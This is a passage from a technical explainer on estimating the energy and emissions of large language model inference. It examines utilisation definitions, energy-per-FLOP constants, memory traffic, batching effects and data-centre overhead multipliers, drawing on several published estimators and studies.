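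That assumption is reasonable, because a chip processes prompt tokens together, and it fits the Azure team's observation that power peaks during prefill. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models both phases for Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 on racks of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips. With 8,000-token prompts, arithmetic takes far longer than data movement during prefill at any practical batch size, but data movement takes longer during decode. When the researchers fitted their model to 111 benchmark runs of the closely related Kimi K2.5, the best fit had chips reaching 65 per cent of their rated speed in phases limited by arithmetic.

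An estimate for long prompts needs separate utilisation figures for prefill and decode. Using the decode figure for both phases will overstate the energy of a document summary by a factor of two or more, and using the prefill figure for both will understate the energy of a long reply by a much larger factor.

### Efficiency in LLMCarbon's equations

LLMCarbon, the carbon model of Faiz and colleagues, replaces the guess at utilisation with a formula. The underlying idea is that every model has an ideal number of chips. With fewer, the model barely fits, and with more, the chips spend their time exchanging data. The tool calls the ratio of achieved to peak speed the hardware efficiency, and equation 6 estimates it for r chips when the ideal number is n:

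efficiency = γ0 × (r ÷ n) × best efficiency, if r is below n

efficiency = γ1 × (n ÷ r) × best efficiency + γ2, if r is above n

The three γ values are constants fitted to data. For GPT-3, the ideal number of V100s is about 1,500, which reach 47 per cent of their peak. OpenAI used 10,000 and reached 19.7 per cent, calculated by dividing the measured 24.6 trillion FLOP/s per chip by the V100's peak of 125 trillion. Faiz and colleagues assume that a mixture-of-experts model reaches about 80 per cent of the best efficiency of its dense base model.

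Equation 7 converts the operation count into time, equation 8 converts time into energy, and equation 9 adds the data centre's overhead:

time = FLOPs ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s × efficiency)

hardware energy = peak power × efficiency × number of chips × time

operational energy = hardware energy × PUE

Equation 8 is a sum over all the hardware, including processors and memory, but the GPUs are enough to show a problem. Faiz and colleagues define the efficiency in equations 7 and 8 in the same words. If it is the same number in both, it appears once below the line and once above it, and cancels:

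hardware energy = peak power × FLOPs ÷ peak FLOP/s

Neither the efficiency nor the number of chips affects the result. A chip that reaches 5 per cent of its peak takes ten times as long as one that reaches 50 per cent, but the formula also assigns it a tenth of the power, so the estimated energy is the same. Real chips don't behave like this, because a GPU waiting for data still draws a large part of its rated power.

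For GPT-3's training run, the shortened formula gives 209 megawatt-hours, the same figure that an outsider would get from the V100's specifications alone. Including the PUE raises this to 230 megawatt-hours, or 99 tonnes of CO2-equivalent. The published footprint is 552 tonnes, and LLMCarbon's own result is 554. The equations give about 552 tonnes only if "peak power × efficiency" in equation 8 is replaced with 330 watts, the measured average power per chip including its share of the server. In equation 8, efficiency therefore has to mean the share of peak power drawn, whereas in equation 7 it means the share of peak speed. Implementing the equations as printed underestimates GPT-3's emissions by a factor of more than five.

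Faiz and colleagues give one worked case for inference, in which GPT-3 runs on 16 A100s with 32 requests at a time, 128 tokens per request and an efficiency of 9.26 per cent. The 4,096 tokens need 1.4 × 10^15 FLOPs. At 9.26 per cent of the A100s' 16-bit peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s each, the batch takes 3.1 seconds, close to the 3 seconds in the original experiment. But it isn't obvious how equation 6 gives 9.26 per cent. Sixteen chips are about 1 per cent of the ideal 1,500, and with γ0 at 1 the efficiency would be 0.5 per cent. Getting to 9.26 per cent takes a γ0 of about 18, which would put the efficiency of a 1,500-chip system far above 100 per cent. The agreement in this case is therefore weak evidence that the formula can predict the utilisation of other inference systems.

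### Compute utilisation, power utilisation and busy time

People use the word "utilisation" for at least three percentages, and mixing them up can change an estimate several times over.

Compute utilisation is the share of a chip's rated peak speed that it achieves. At lower utilisation, the same work takes longer and so uses more energy. Some papers call compute utilisation hardware efficiency or model FLOP utilisation (MFU).

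Power utilisation is the power drawn divided by the rated maximum, so a lower value means less energy. It tends to rise and fall with the chip's speed as a percentage of its peak, but not in proportion. The Google chips that trained the Switch Transformer reached 28 per cent of their peak speed, and their average power, including the rest of the server, was 54 per cent of the chip's rating. The gap is much wider in Epoch AI's estimate, at 10 per cent for speed and 70 per cent for power.

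The third percentage, which monitoring tools such as Nvidia's nvidia-smi display as "GPU utilisation", is the share of recent time in which the chip was running at least one program. A chip that spends nine tenths of its time waiting for memory still counts as running, so the display can show 100 per cent while compute utilisation is 10 per cent. An estimator who divides by a displayed 95 per cent as if it were compute utilisation will get nearly the ideal running time and perhaps a tenth of the true energy. The displayed percentage is useful for working out how much of the day the chips have no work. The 50 per cent that Patel and Ahmad include for idle time is of this kind, and they apply it alongside a separate assumption about FLOP utilisation.

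It is not always clear from the name which percentage an author means. *Breaking the ICE* (Sikand, Mehra and colleagues, 2025) describes an estimator called R-ICE, whose default "hardware utilization" is 26 per cent, taken from the study of BLOOM. R-ICE predicts how long a reply takes from benchmark timings and multiplies this by the number of GPUs, their rated power and the 26 per cent. Because the timings already reflect the chips' actual speed, the 26 per cent must be power utilisation. It is also close to the average power of about 25 per cent that Epoch AI cites from the BLOOM study.

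Mistaking BLOOM's 26 per cent power figure for compute utilisation would mean dividing by it instead of multiplying, which raises the estimate instead of lowering it. Using 26 per cent in place of the 10 per cent for speed would reduce the running example from 0.3 to 0.11 watt-hours. Using it in place of the 70 per cent for power happens to give 0.11 too, but this is also wrong. BLOOM's chips drew little power because they had little to do, so their compute utilisation would have been low as well. The power and speed percentages should come from the same test, or at least from similar conditions, so that a power figure from an almost idle server is not combined with a speed from a busy one.

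Digital4Better's *Methodology applied to generative AI* uses a training value of 40 per cent compute utilisation for inference too, and assumes that GPUs run at full power. The value falls within a range of 25 to 50 per cent that it bases on Nvidia's benchmarks. For training, 40 per cent is close. Meta reported 30.84 million GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, and the 6ND count of 3.65 × 10^25 FLOPs implies that its H100s averaged 33 per cent utilisation.

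For inference, 40 per cent utilisation is hard to reconcile with prices. At that rate, an H100 would generate a million tokens of Llama 3.1 405B in 0.57 hours, which would cost about $1.14 in rent. Providers charging $3.50 for those tokens would be spending only a third of the price on GPUs, even though many firms compete to sell the same model.

| Source | Value | Setting | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
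| Faiz and colleagues | 19.7% | Training GPT-3 on 10,000 V100s | Compute |
| Faiz and colleagues | 47% | Training GPT-3 on the ideal 1,500 V100s | Compute |
| Faiz and colleagues | 9.26% | GPT-3 inference on 16 A100s | Compute |
| Epoch AI | 10% | GPT-4o inference on H100s | Compute |
| Digital4Better | 40% | Training and inference on H100s | Compute |
| Epoch AI | 70% | Steady inference load | Power |
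| Sikand and colleagues | 26% | BLOOM on a lightly used server | Power |
| Patel and Ahmad | 50% | ChatGPT in early 2023 | Busy time |

Only the utilisation figures of 19.7 and 47 per cent for training GPT-3 and the two power figures are based on direct measurements, and none of those measurements was made on a commercial chatbot.

### Effective energy per FLOP

Dividing the power by the speed gives a single number that makes estimates easy to compare. This is the effective energy per FLOP:

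effective energy per FLOP = (rated power × power utilisation) ÷ (peak FLOP/s × compute utilisation)

Energy per FLOP is usually given in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. An H100 at its rated peak uses 700 watts ÷ 989 trillion FLOP/s = 0.71 pJ per FLOP. Epoch AI's assumptions give 1,050 watts ÷ 98.9 trillion FLOP/s = 10.6 pJ, fifteen times as much. The two utilisation figures (70 per cent of peak power and 10 per cent of peak FLOP/s) account for a factor of 7, and power used outside the GPU accounts for a further factor of 2.1. In the running example, each picojoule per FLOP adds 0.028 watt-hours.

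Effective energy per FLOP covers everything the chip does while the FLOPs are under way, including waiting and moving data, and it changes with the load, the batch size and the system boundary. In training GPT-3, OpenAI's V100s used 13.4 pJ per FLOP, including their share of the server's energy, while the chip's rating implies 2.4 pJ. The cross-check by de Vries gives about 15 pJ per FLOP if all of the energy goes to output tokens. That is only 1.4 times Epoch AI's value, so most of the tenfold difference between the two estimates comes from the number of FLOPs.

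Several calculators skip the utilisation step and use a constant energy per FLOP. Inference.net's *LLM Token Production Energy Cost Calculator* assumes 6.59 × 10^11 FLOPs per joule and doubles this for 16-bit numbers. In its default example, a model with 32 billion active parameters uses 0.016 kilowatt-hours to generate a million tokens, including a PUE of 1.2. Without the PUE, this is 0.76 pJ per FLOP. To achieve that, an H100 drawing its full 700 watts would have to run at 93 per cent of its peak speed. The page describes the constant as a conservative estimate. It warns that the calculation leaves out memory, but suggests that the result is still a good approximation for mixture-of-experts models. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, the energy use would be more than ten times higher.

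jamanota, a Python package, assumes 2.83 × 10^12 FLOPs per joule, or 0.35 pJ per FLOP. Its code comments show that the developers divided 1,979 trillion FLOP/s by 700 watts. Both numbers are in Nvidia's H100 datasheet, but the 16-bit speed has an asterisk. According to Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page, the asterisk means "with sparsity", and the values without it are half as high. The higher speed applies when half of the numbers in a matrix are zeros that the chip can skip, which isn't the case in ordinary language models. The package's constant is therefore twice the chip's real maximum FLOPs per joule, before any allowance for utilisation.

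Vartziotis and colleagues use two constants for energy per FLOP. The first, 0.52 pJ, comes from microbenchmarks, small test programs that isolate the energy of the H100's arithmetic units. It is lower than 0.71 pJ because it leaves out the rest of the chip. The second is an effective constant for models about which little is known, and is meant to include memory and utilisation as well. But their table of energy per token uses 0.52 pJ instead, so its figures include neither. They also count 6 FLOPs per parameter instead of 2, which makes up for part of the omission by tripling the result to 1.56 pJ per FLOP the chip actually performs.

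Their fuller estimator also includes memory traffic. For Llama 3.3 with 500 input and 500 output tokens, it gives 0.171 watt-hours, or 4.4 pJ per FLOP when the count uses the correct factor of 2. That is much closer to the GPU's share of Epoch AI's estimate, about 5 pJ per FLOP.

The table applies each constant to the 10^14 FLOPs of the running example.

| Estimate | pJ per FLOP | What the energy covers | Running example |
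|---|---|---|---|
| jamanota | 0.35 | GPU at an unreachable peak | 0.010 Wh |
| Vartziotis and colleagues, arithmetic only | 0.52 | Arithmetic units | 0.014 Wh |
| H100 specifications | 0.71 | GPU at its rated peak | 0.020 Wh |
| Inference.net's calculator | 0.76 | GPU near its rated peak | 0.021 Wh |
| Digital4Better | 2.7 | GPU, server and PUE of 1.2 | 0.075 Wh |
| Epoch AI | 10.6 | GPU, server and data centre | 0.295 Wh |

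The lowest and highest results differ by a factor of thirty for the same model, reply and chip. Differences in system boundary explain about a factor of two. The rest comes from different assumptions about chip utilisation. The four rows with the lowest energy don't account for the time the chip spends waiting, which makes up most of decode.

### What 8-bit arithmetic changes

Providers often store a model's weights as 8-bit numbers to save memory and time. The H100's 8-bit peak is 1,979 trillion operations per second without sparsity, twice its 16-bit peak, at the same 700 watts, so the rated energy per operation halves to 0.35 pJ. Inference.net's calculator also halves its energy figure when the user selects 8-bit numbers.

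Running a real service in 8-bit halves the energy per token if the chip processes twice as many tokens per second at the same power. If the speed doesn't change, using the 8-bit peak only lowers the utilisation percentage. A chip performing 129 trillion operations per second is at 13 per cent of the lower peak and 6.5 per cent of the 8-bit peak, but uses the same energy either way. A utilisation figure is therefore incomplete without the precision of the peak it is measured against.

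Halving Epoch AI's 0.3 watt-hours because GPT-4o probably runs with 8-bit numbers would count the saving twice. The prices behind the 10 per cent came from 8-bit services, so the speed they imply already includes the gain. Putting that speed directly into the estimate gives 0.23 watt-hours.

Choosing a peak is harder for newer models, because one model can mix precisions. In its 2026 model of Kimi K2.6, Epoch AI assumes 4-bit numbers for the weights and 8-bit for attention. It divides each part of the operation count by the chip's peak for that precision, then adds the two times. Dividing the whole count by a single 16-bit peak would make the arithmetic for such a model look several times slower than the chip can perform it.

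## Adding memory traffic and batching, which operation counts leave out

A chip generating text spends most of its time fetching the model's weights from memory, which a FLOP count leaves out. Epoch AI's estimate accounts for this time by assuming a low compute utilisation, which works if the percentage is taken from a server with a similar load. Counting the memory traffic directly shows why load matters so much, but it requires the batch size (the number of requests a chip processes together), which outsiders rarely know.

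### Why memory limits decoding

A GPU stores the weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips next to the processor. The processor's own caches are far smaller. An A100's main cache holds only 40 megabytes, while 70 billion 16-bit weights take up 140 gigabytes. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) models which data stay in that cache from one operation to the next. Large grids of weights don't fit, so the chip has to read them from HBM each time it uses them. During decode, it reads the whole set again for every new token, because it can't start on a token until it knows the previous one.

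Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, gives the shortest possible time for one decode step:

step time = (weight bytes + KV-cache bytes) ÷ memory bandwidth

An H100 reads at most 3,350 gigabytes per second, so reading the model's 140 gigabytes of weights takes 42 milliseconds of chip time. (The model needs at least two H100s, which split the work.) The 140 billion FLOPs for one token take 0.14 milliseconds at the chip's 16-bit peak, so a chip that serves one request at a time can't exceed about 0.3 per cent compute utilisation. Each additional request in the batch adds arithmetic but no weight reads, so utilisation rises with batch size. Ignoring the KV cache, it takes about 30 requests to reach Epoch AI's 10 per cent, and nearly 300 before arithmetic becomes the limit.

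Real chips are slower than their memory bandwidth alone implies. Chen timed models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four GPUs, one request at a time. For Qwen-2.5-7B, an H100 needed 14.8 milliseconds per step, nearly four times its theoretical 3.9, while the L4, a cheaper chip with a tenth of the bandwidth, came within about 20 per cent of its minimum. Chen attributes the gap to the fixed time that the host processor takes to launch each small program on the GPU. Replaying a recorded sequence of launches made the H100 26 per cent faster and the L4 only 3 per cent faster, which supports this explanation, but most of the H100's gap remained.

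### The energy of one step and the effect of batching

Vartziotis and colleagues use 11.68 picojoules for each bit that an H100 reads from HBM. For the 70-billion-parameter model, one decode step costs:

70 billion × 16 bits × 11.68 pJ = 13.1 joules to read the weights

70 billion × 2 FLOPs × 0.52 pJ = 0.07 joules of arithmetic per token

Over a 500-token reply, an unbatched server would use 1.8 watt-hours on weight reads and 0.01 on arithmetic.

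The 11.68 picojoules include more than the energy used by the memory chips. For the A100, Karfakis and colleagues use 13.1 picojoules per bit, 4.6 for the memory and 8.5 for moving data across the GPU. *RPU* (2026), a proposal for a new inference chip, cites 3.44 picojoules per bit for HBM3e, a recent type of high-bandwidth memory, alone. Using that figure would give 3.9 joules per step and leave out more than two thirds of the energy.

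A batch shares the weight read. The server fetches each weight once per step and uses it for every request, while the arithmetic per token stays the same:

| Requests in the batch | Weight reads per token | Arithmetic per token | 500-token reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.1 J | 0.07 J | 1.83 Wh |
| 8 | 1.6 J | 0.07 J | 0.24 Wh |
| 32 | 0.41 J | 0.07 J | 0.067 Wh |
| 180 | 0.07 J | 0.07 J | 0.020 Wh |
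| 1,000 | 0.01 J | 0.07 J | 0.012 Wh |

The two amounts of energy are equal at a batch size of about 180. This holds for a dense model of any size with 16-bit weights, because both amounts grow in proportion to the parameter count.

The table leaves out the KV cache, which requests can't share unless they begin with the same text. Generating each new token requires reading the stored keys and values of every earlier token in its conversation. With 80 layers, a width of 8,192, and no sharing of keys and values between attention heads, that is 2.6 megabytes per earlier token, which takes about 0.25 millijoules to read. At 300 tokens of context, the KV reads already use as much energy as the arithmetic. At 10,000 tokens, they use 2.4 joules per new token, which is more than the weight reads use per token in any batch larger than five, so bigger batches save little energy.

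Measurements show the same flattening, but at very different batch sizes. In *Understanding Efficiency* (2026), decode energy per token levelled off at a batch size of about four, while prefill energy per token stayed flat because arithmetic limits prefill speed. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) also reports that moderate batching often captures most of the gain, with the turning point depending on the model and context length. Across its runs, energy per token varied 447-fold while smoothed power readings varied only 2.8-fold, so estimating energy per token from a power reading also requires the throughput.

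Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, combine these parts in one formula:

energy per token = c + α × (weight bytes ÷ batch size) + β × KV bytes + P × time per token

The batch size here is the average number of tokens the server produces per step, since requests finish at different times and a configured maximum may never fill. The last term covers the power a chip draws just by being on. The four constants must be fitted for each combination of model, hardware and software. With the constants fixed, the formula came within 3.73 per cent of the average measured energy in every held-out test condition, across three models on two generations of Nvidia GPUs. Those tests used the observed decode time, so predicting the energy of a system that nobody has run would also require predicting its speed.

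Multiplying run time by one typical power figure is a weak substitute for counting memory traffic. Karfakis and colleagues found that A100 runs with durations within 10 per cent of each other differed in energy use by up to 6.6 times. Part of the difference comes from arithmetic that no FLOP formula includes. The GPU's matrix unit works on blocks of fixed width, and when the batch is small it fills the unused part of a block with zeros. When running Llama 3.1 8B, an A100 issued up to 64 times as many operations as the model required. Multiplying by zero takes less energy than ordinary arithmetic, but the padding and its associated data movement still accounted for up to a fifth of the energy that depends on activity.

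### Batching in a mixture-of-experts model

In the running example, with 100 billion active parameters, reading the active weights once takes 18.7 joules. Without batching, the weight reads for a 500-token reply would take 2.6 watt-hours, about nine times Epoch AI's figure for the whole query. The GPU's share of that figure is 0.14 watt-hours, of which arithmetic accounts for 0.014. If the model were dense, the remainder would cover the weight reads only at a batch size of 20 or more.

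But Epoch AI assumes a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters in total, and the requests in a batch don't all use the same quarter of them. If each token picks its experts independently, eight tokens together need about 90 per cent of the experts, and a few dozen need practically all. Each step then reads close to 400 billion weights, which takes 75 joules, and the batch size has to be about 85 to stay within the same energy budget. So the active parameter count is the right input for the arithmetic but too low for the memory traffic of a large batch. This problem doesn't arise with the formula of Niu and colleagues, which covers only dense models.

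### An estimator with fitted memory factors

The July 2026 estimator of Vartziotis and colleagues has separate terms for computation and memory. For a model with N parameters, l layers and width h, the energy of one request is

energy = FLOPs × 0.52 pJ + (weight reads + KV writes + KV reads) × 11.68 pJ × η

The FLOPs include the mistaken six operations per parameter. The three kinds of memory traffic, in bits, are:

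| Traffic | Formula for 16-bit numbers |
|---|---|
| Weight reads | 16 × N × γ |
| KV writes | 32 × l × h × output tokens |
| KV reads | 32 × l × h × (input × output + output × (output − 1) ÷ 2) × s |

The bracket in the last row adds up the context that each new token reads, so the KV reads grow with the square of the reply length. The factors γ, s and η are fitted, while the other parts follow from the model's design. The factor s accounts for inefficient KV reads, and η for inefficient use of memory in general. Both grow with model size.

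The weight-read factor is where batching enters. It is defined as

γ = 0.10 × (N ÷ 24 billion)^0.8

and gives 0.24 for 70 billion parameters. That factor applies to the whole request. A 500-token reply takes 500 decode steps and, without batching, 500 full reads of the weights, but the formula includes 0.24 of a single read, or 0.68 after multiplying by η. The weight reads come to 9 joules instead of 6,540, as if about 740 requests had shared each step.

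Vartziotis and colleagues justify the reduction mainly by on-chip caching and better overlap between computation and memory access. Neither can account for it, because the weights are thousands of times larger than the cache, and overlap saves time without reducing the number of bits that move. Only batching can spread a weight read over hundreds of tokens. Their estimator assumes a single request and doesn't model batching explicitly, though they say γ stands in for its effect on weight reads.

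The calibration explains this, because γ absorbs any measured energy that the other terms don't account for. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the measured total was 0.18 watt-hours, a tenth of what unbatched 16-bit weight reads alone would use, so the measured system almost certainly served many requests together. Its batch size is built into γ, and users can't change it. For a private server that handles one request at a time, the estimator would give 0.17 watt-hours for a request that needs more than ten times as much. Vartziotis and colleagues do advise refitting the factors for a different batching regime. Their finding that weight reads are negligible also holds only at the batch size implicit in the fit.

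### The "sweet spots" study

Pizzini Cavagna, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Determining Energy Efficiency Sweet Spots in Production LLM Inference*, took the opposite approach in February 2026. They derived the shape of the energy curve from operation counts and let measurements set all the constants. Their FLOPs-based formula for the energy per output token, with n_in input tokens and n_out output tokens, is

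θ0 + θ1 × n_in² ÷ n_out + θ2 × n_in + θ3 × n_in ÷ n_out + θ4 × n_out

The terms divided by n_out represent the energy used to process the prompt, spread over the reply. The θ2 and θ4 terms represent the energy used to attend to a longer context. A second version adds θ5 ÷ n_out for memory access, because prefill has to read the weights once however short the prompt is.

The researchers tested 13 open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, each on a single H100, with prompts and replies of 64 to 4,096 tokens in powers of two. Each test ran 1,000 requests with a maximum batch of 1,024, and they sampled GPU power every half second. The FLOPs-based formula had a mean error of 2.27 per cent, and the version that included memory had a mean error of 1.79 per cent. Assuming a constant energy per token gave an error of 130 per cent.

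The researchers fitted the formulas to each model separately and measured these errors on the same runs, with five or six constants for at most 49 combinations of lengths. The small errors show that the curve has the right shape, but not that it can make accurate predictions for a new model or server. The version with memory fits better, but this is weak evidence about memory. Attention arithmetic and KV reads grow in the same way with the two lengths, so the fit can't separate their contributions to θ2.

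An older formula, from *Offline Energy-Optimal LLM Serving* (Wilkins, Keshav and Mortier, 2024), estimates energy from only the input length, the output length and their product. Its fits explained more than 96 per cent of the variation in the paper's own A100 measurements, but the experiments fixed the batch size at 32 and turned off the KV cache, which a normal service uses. When refitted to the H100 runs, the formula had a mean error of 31 per cent.

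Across the 13 models, efficiency peaked with 64-token prompts and replies of 128 to 256 tokens. It was lowest with 4,096-token prompts and 64-token replies, on average 33 times lower than each model's best. Efficiency peaks at an intermediate reply length because a longer reply spreads the energy used to process the prompt over more tokens, but also makes the model read a longer context for each new token. For Llama 3.1 8B and a 64-token prompt, the formula gives a best reply length of 290 tokens, and 256 was the best of the lengths tested.

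The sweet spot minimises energy per output token, but total energy still rises with every token, so it is not a way to save energy on a given question. With the fitted constants for Llama 3.1 8B, answering a 64-token prompt uses about 3.4 joules for a 64-token reply and about 9 joules for a 256-token reply.

The formula has no term for batch size, although batch size had a large effect in the same experiments. For Llama 3.2 1B, lowering the maximum batch from 1,024 to 64 cut peak efficiency from 121 to 49 tokens per joule. Batch size mattered much less with 4,096-token replies, where raising the maximum from 256 to 1,024 increased efficiency only from 47 to 52 tokens per joule. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues attribute this smaller effect to memory bandwidth, which fits the KV arithmetic above. Their constants therefore describe a saturated server. A lightly loaded one would use more energy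 per token and reach peak efficiency at different lengths. With only ten requests, Falcon-RW 7B peaked at 2.25 tokens per joule instead of 18.8, and at a longer reply length.

### Techniques that change FLOPs and energy by different amounts

**Grouped-query attention.** In standard attention, every attention head (one of several parallel units in a layer) has its own keys and values. Grouped-query attention lets several heads share them, which shrinks the KV cache. Each head still compares its query with every earlier token, so attention FLOPs hardly change. Comparing models that share keys and values to different degrees can therefore separate the effect of cache size from that of FLOPs, which a fit to one model can't do. The table's last column is the θ2 that Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues fitted, the extra energy per generated token for each token in the prompt. The other columns follow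 from the models' dimensions.

| Model | Heads sharing one set | Attention FLOPs per context token | KV bytes per context token | Fitted energy per context token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 1 | 0.52 million | 524,000 | 144 microjoules |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 0.52 million | 131,000 | 36 microjoules |
| Qwen 2 7B | 7 | 0.40 million | 57,000 | 15 microjoules |

OPT and Llama need the same number of attention FLOPs, but Llama uses a quarter of the energy, in line with its smaller cache. An estimate based on operation counts would miss this saving. In all three models, energy closely tracks the number of bytes moved, but it is nearly three times what 11.68 picojoules per bit would give. The power the chip draws while waiting for data is a likely reason for the excess.

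Quantising weights from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers cuts the weight traffic to a quarter and leaves the operation count unchanged. For the 70-billion-parameter model, reading the weights would take 3.3 joules per step instead of 13.1, and would use as much energy as 16-bit arithmetic at a batch size of 45 instead of 180. The saving is therefore large on a lightly loaded server and small on a busy one.

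Whether a server achieves the saving depends on its software. On an L4, Chen found that one widely used 4-bit format reduced the time per step only from 62 to 59 milliseconds, while another, with code written for that generation of chip, reduced it to 17. *I measured 360+ configs*, a post on the Hugging Face forum, reports that quantisation often raised energy use, but it relies on the poster's own measurements of a single quantisation library, so it is a warning more than a general result. *Position* (2026) gives about 3.5 joules per token for models of around 65 billion parameters on H100s at a batch of eight, and about 1.2 joules with 4-bit weights, though the two figures come from different studies with different software. The constants above give 1.6 and 0.45 joules, so weight reads and arithmetic explain less than half of either measurement.

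In speculative decoding, a draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, so one read of the weights can yield several tokens. Suppose the large model processes five positions per pass and the reply gains three tokens on average. FLOPs per useful token then rise by two thirds, and weight reads per useful token fall by two thirds. On an unbatched server with the 70-billion-parameter model, energy falls from 13.2 to about 4.5 joules per token. At a batch size of 180, the energy saved on weight reads equals the energy added by the extra arithmetic. In larger batches the technique increases energy use, even without counting the draft model. A FLOP-based estimate would show an increase in all three cases.

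### Simulating the scheduler

A batch size isn't a fixed property of a service. It depends on how many requests arrive, how long they are and how the server groups them, and a simulator can work it out from those inputs. Özcan, Wiesner and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Energy Consumption and Carbon Emissions of LLM Inference via Simulations*, added a power model to Vidur, an existing simulator of language-model servers. Vidur generates a stream of requests, lets a scheduler assign them to batches, and predicts how long the GPU takes over each stage. Those times give the compute utilisation of each stage, so the user doesn't have to assume one. The power then follows from

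power = idle power + (maximum power − idle power) × (compute utilisation ÷ 45%)^0.7

For an A100, which draws 100 watts idle and 400 at most, the power curve gives 205 watts at 10 per cent utilisation. If the same curve held for an H100, which Özcan and colleagues list at 60 watts idle and 700 at most, the H100 would draw 283 watts. That is 40 per cent of its maximum, compared with the 70 per cent Epoch AI assumes, and it would reduce the GPU's share of the energy in the running example from 0.14 to 0.08 watt-hours.

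The power curve is the weakest part of the method. Özcan and colleagues chose the exponent of 0.7 because it seemed plausible. They didn't fit it to data or compare the results with measured power. At 10 per cent utilisation, the estimated draw of the A100 would be 241 watts with an exponent of 0.5 and 167 watts with an exponent of 1. Compute utilisation is also only a rough guide to power when a workload is mostly memory traffic, as Karfakis and colleagues' comparison of runs with equal durations suggests.

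The simulations are more useful for comparing ways of running a server. Özcan and colleagues simulated Llama 3 8B on an A100 and raised the maximum batch size from 1 to 128. The actual batch size grew more slowly than the limit because there weren't always enough requests waiting, and the energy savings tapered off beyond a limit of 16. For a fixed set of 16,384 requests, total energy fell as requests arrived faster and settled near 0.5 kilowatt-hours, or about 0.03 watt-hours per request, above eight requests per second. The energy a 34-billion-parameter model used for the same work ranged from 0.16 to 0.56 kilowatt-hours across nine ways of dividing it among GPUs.

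Such a simulation requires the model's design, the type and number of GPUs, how the model is split among them, the request rate, the spread of prompt and reply lengths, the scheduling rule and the batch limit. A company can read most of these from its own logs, but an outsider studying a commercial chatbot would have to guess nearly all of them. The simulator is most accurate at around 85 per cent of a server's maximum load.

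*TokenPowerSandbox* (2026) reports that a model fitted at one level of load can fail sharply at another, even with the right inputs. The tool uses simulation only to narrow down the server settings, then runs a short measured test of the candidates, followed by a full measured run of the intended workload.

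## Adding overheads and converting energy to emissions

GPUs use only part of the energy a service consumes. The ordinary processors and memory in the same servers also draw power, operators keep some servers on standby for busy periods, and the building needs power for cooling and voltage conversion. An energy figure's system boundary defines what it includes. Moving that boundary from the chip to the whole building roughly doubles an estimate. The power source can change the emissions more than tenfold.

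### Two figures for the same Gemini prompt

The study of Gemini by Elsworth and colleagues shows what the boundary does to the figure for a real service. They took power readings from all the servers that ran Gemini, including those for the smaller models that classify prompts and route them. They also recorded how long each server stood idle while reserved for a model. They added up the energy over a day or more and divided it by the number of prompts. For the median text prompt in May 2025, the result was:

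| Component | Watt-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Active accelerators | 0.14 | 58% |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 10% |
| Cooling and power delivery | 0.02 | 8% |
| Total | 0.24 | |

"Accelerator" is the general term for AI chips, which covers GPUs and Google's own TPUs.

Elsworth and colleagues also give 0.10 watt-hours for the same prompt, to show what a narrower method would report. That figure counts only the accelerators, and only in the tenth of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt, to imitate a benchmark on a busy machine. Across all data centres, the accelerators used 0.14 watt-hours. The difference between 0.10 and 0.24 is therefore a factor of 1.4 for busier machines multiplied by a factor of 1.7 for the boundary. Someone who has estimated accelerator energy at an average load should multiply by 1.7 to match Google's boundary, because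 multiplying by 2.4 would correct for the load a second time.

To get the median of 0.24 watt-hours, Elsworth and colleagues calculate the average energy per prompt for each model behind Gemini, rank the models by that average, and report the figure for the model that serves the middle prompt. They chose this method because a few prompts with very high token counts, or on models with little traffic, use a disproportionate amount of energy. The result describes a typical prompt well, but multiplying it by the number of prompts would not give Gemini's total energy use.

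Their estimate stops at the data centre and leaves out the internet connection, the user's device, data storage and the training of the model. They estimate that the network inside the data centre uses a negligible amount of energy for a text prompt.

### How much to add to the chip's energy

Few operators publish such a breakdown, so most estimates start from the GPU and apply a multiplier for the rest. The multipliers in use range from about 1.6 to 2.4. Elsworth and colleagues report that AI Energy Score, a benchmark that measures GPU energy, suggests adding 30 per cent for the host and then multiplying by a PUE of 1.2, which gives the low figure. The high figure comes from Epoch AI, which used Nvidia's specifications for its GB200 systems to estimate the power breakdown of a large AI data centre. It multiplies GPU power by 1.53 for the rest of the server, by 1.14 for switches and management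 computers, and by 1.4 for the building.

| Source | Servers and other computing equipment | Building | Total multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Energy Score | 1.30 | 1.2 | 1.56 |
| Elsworth and colleagues | 1.57, including idle machines | 1.09 | 1.72 |
| *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* | 1.74 | 1.2 | 2.09 |
| Epoch AI, H100 | 1.82 | 1.18 | 2.14 |
| Epoch AI, GB200 at peak | 1.74 | 1.4 | 2.44 |

The GPUs in the running example use about 0.14 watt-hours, so these multipliers would put the whole query anywhere from 0.21 to 0.34.

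The two highest multipliers come from rated maximum power, and the 1.72 comes from meter readings. Rated power is useful for sizing a grid connection but can mislead in an energy estimate, because the parts of a server don't all run at their maximum together and cooling works hardest at peak load. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, writes that GPUs may account for 50 to 60 per cent of the energy used in very large data centres, which gives a multiplier of 1.7 to 2. Google's 58 per cent is within that range. Ostrovsky says the chips receive less than half of the power in an AI data centre, which fits the peak figure better.

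The host server is the most uncertain overhead. A DGX server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, of which its eight H100s account for 5.6, so the other components can add 4.6 kilowatts, or 82 per cent of the GPUs' rated power. Haverford College's *Methodology*, which describes a browser extension that estimates the footprint of ChatGPT and Google AI requests, uses a fixed 1.2 kilowatts for the same components, or 21 per cent. In Google's measurements, host processors and memory added 43 per cent to the accelerators' energy.

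### Counting an overhead twice

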